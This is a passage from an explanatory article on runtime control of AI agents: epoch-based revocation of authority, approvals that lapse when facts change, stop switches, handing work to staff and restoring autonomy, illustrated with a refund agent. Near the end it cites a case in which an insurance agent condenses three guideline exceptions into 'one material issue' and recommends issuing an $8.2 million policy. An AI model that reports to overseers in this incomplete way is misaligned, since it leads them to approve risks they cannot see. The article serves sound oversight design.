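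The retailer's policy might limit the agent to paying for parcels with a complete record if more than 20% of courier scans are late, and to drafting decisions if the audit score reaches 4. Writing these rules down in advance means that nobody has to argue about them when staff are busy.

Reducing an agent's authority doesn't automatically stop actions it has already set in motion. Shajari therefore gives each state of authority a version number, called the epoch, which goes up by one whenever effective authority changes. Every approved action carries the epoch in force at approval. Just before the action takes effect, software compares that epoch with the current one and rejects the action if they differ. If the agent queues 30 refunds under epoch 7 and an alarm moves the system to epoch 8, the payment software rejects all 30, and any that still make sense need a new decision.

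Shajari tested this on a simulated trading agent. Under normal market conditions, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own, although its ceiling was $30,000. When the test switched the market to an unfamiliar state, the evidence no longer applied, even though it had not expired. The agent could then only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority under a third epoch. After the change from the first epoch to the second, an order approved under the first never reached the simulated broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended.

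Another test applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious policy imposed the $1,000 limit, while the more tolerant one let the agent keep placing live orders of up to $5,000. The framework therefore leaves the hard judgement about risk to whoever writes the policy.

Shajari designed the framework, wrote the tests and has applied for patents in the area. He didn't compare the framework with well-built existing systems that recheck permissions. The tests also told the software directly that the market had changed. In practice, an epoch can't change until someone notices the problem. All of the refund agent's payments, including the wrong ones, would carry a current epoch during the day and a half before the audit alarm.

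### When an approval goes out of date before the action

An individual approval can go out of date even if the agent's general authority hasn't changed. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the claim now needs a senior reviewer and the agent's approval no longer covers it.

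The proposed solution separates the approval, which is a decision someone made, from the allowance, which is current permission to carry it out. The system records every fact, rule and authority that the approval relied on. If any of these changes, the allowance lapses and the system makes a new decision. Immediately before payment, it checks that the allowance is still current. In this example, checking the amount again at payment would also have caught the problem. The record is more useful when something other than the amount changes, for instance when an inspector reports a new defect in a building after a senior underwriter has approved the policy.

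Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases through this system and a simpler one that never rechecked an approval. In 15 cases, a later change made the approval out of date. The full system stopped 14 of those actions and arranged compensation for the other, which was already under way when the facts changed. The simpler system let all 15 through. But the researchers wrote the cases themselves and acknowledge that the simpler system was designed not to recheck, so the comparison doesn't show an advantage over software that reapplies its rules at payment.

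The checks also made more work for people. The full system sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, while the simpler one sent five. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as relevant made 74 new decisions and unnecessarily cancelled five approvals. The version that tracked only the listed facts did neither. But if the list omits something important, an outdated approval will stay in force.

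For a refund, the list would include the order total, the courier's record, any earlier refund on the same order and the return policy. Suppose the agent approves a £45 refund at 10:00, and a member of staff refunds the same order by phone at 10:02. If the agent's payment is still pending at 10:05, the software should cancel it.

### Stopping an action halfway

To issue a refund, the agent decides whether to approve it, sends the payment, updates the order and tells the customer. If someone uses the stop switch after the payment but before the update, the refund still appears unpaid, and staff may pay it again. If the customer has received the message but not the money, the retailer has promised a refund that it still has to deliver.

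The stop switch should block new refunds and unsent payments but let ordinary software finish the records for payments already sent. It should also list everything the agent left incomplete. If the agent handles 100 requests an hour and each takes three minutes, about five will be in progress at any moment, few enough for staff to check easily by hand.

A payment can also go through without the software receiving confirmation. If the software tries again, the customer may get the money twice. If both attempts carry the same unique reference, a payment service that supports such references can recognise the second as a repeat. Bhadane and colleagues stress that checking an approval before payment doesn't guarantee that the payment happens only once.

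A short gap also remains between the final check and the moment the payment service accepts the instruction. Closing it completely requires the service's cooperation. Shajari notes that once the service has accepted a payment, no later change of epoch can prevent it. The retailer can then only ask for the money back.

### Giving the work back to people

Withdrawing the agent's autonomy sends 1,000 ordinary requests a day back to staff. If each takes four minutes to decide, that is about 67 hours of work a day, which requires nine people. Suppose the retailer halved its refund team in November and can find only four people. They can handle 450 requests a day, so the backlog grows by 550 a day. The retailer soon breaks its promise to decide within 24 hours, and staff under that pressure will make mistakes too.

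Staff would need only a minute to approve each decision the agent drafts, or about 17 hours a day in total. But they miss most of the agent's mistakes, and they would be approving its proposals just when it is less reliable. Late refunds annoy people, but wrong payments can't be recalled, so it may be better to have staff decide the expensive requests themselves and tell the other customers to expect a delay.

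The retailer can prepare by naming the people who would take over and having them handle one full day's requests as a drill. The daily audit also helps because staff who decide 100 requests a day on their own stay in practice.

People who take over from an agent need the facts as well as the agent's account of them. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, software finds three exceptions to the guidelines in an application to insure $8.2 million of property. The agent reduces them to "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy, and a junior underwriter approves it from that summary. A refund that comes back to staff should therefore include the order, the courier's record and the customer's messages.

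### Restoring autonomy

The retailer should usually restore the agent's authority more slowly than it withdrew it. It first needs to find the cause of the problem. If it fixes the problem by changing the agent's instructions, the old approval has lapsed under its own terms and the agent needs a new test. Test cases are easy to collect because staff are already deciding the live requests, and the agent can run in shadow alongside them. About 300 cases may be enough if the agent's true error rate is 1%, and the four staff decide that many in less than a day. Spreading the cases over several days is still wise, because one afternoon may not include the conditions that caused the problem.

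Without such a delay, the agent may switch back and forth between levels of autonomy. Suppose the retailer withdraws autonomy whenever the last 50 audited cases contain two or more mistakes, and restores it as soon as they contain fewer. An agent with a steady 2% error rate will fail that test about 26% of the time, so staff would keep taking over the work and handing it back even though the agent's error rate hadn't changed. Shajari suggests either setting a higher standard for restoring autonomy than for keeping it, as AWS's tiers do, or requiring a minimum waiting period. He adds that neither should delay reducing autonomy after a confirmed serious failure.

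He also warns that an attacker could trigger cuts to the agent's autonomy. Fraudsters might send hundreds of strange requests to get the agent suspended, hoping that overworked staff will approve false claims. The retailer can make this harder by responding to unusual inputs with extra audits and by suspending the agent only for confirmed mistakes or a change named in the approval.

Sometimes the original conditions return. In a second simulation, Conlon and colleagues added obstacles partway through a trip and later removed them. The robot's confidence fell and then recovered, as it should. If courier scans are late for three days and then return to normal, the November evidence applies again, and the retailer can restore the agent's authority after, say, a full day of on-time scans.

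Before doing so, it should check that nothing else changed in those three days. For example, the agent may have saved misleading notes about customers while the scans were late, so it may no longer match the agent the retailer tested, even though conditions are back to normal. Refunds the agent approved before the interruption also need new decisions, because under Bhadane and colleagues' rules a lapsed allowance stays lapsed even if every fact returns to its earlier value.
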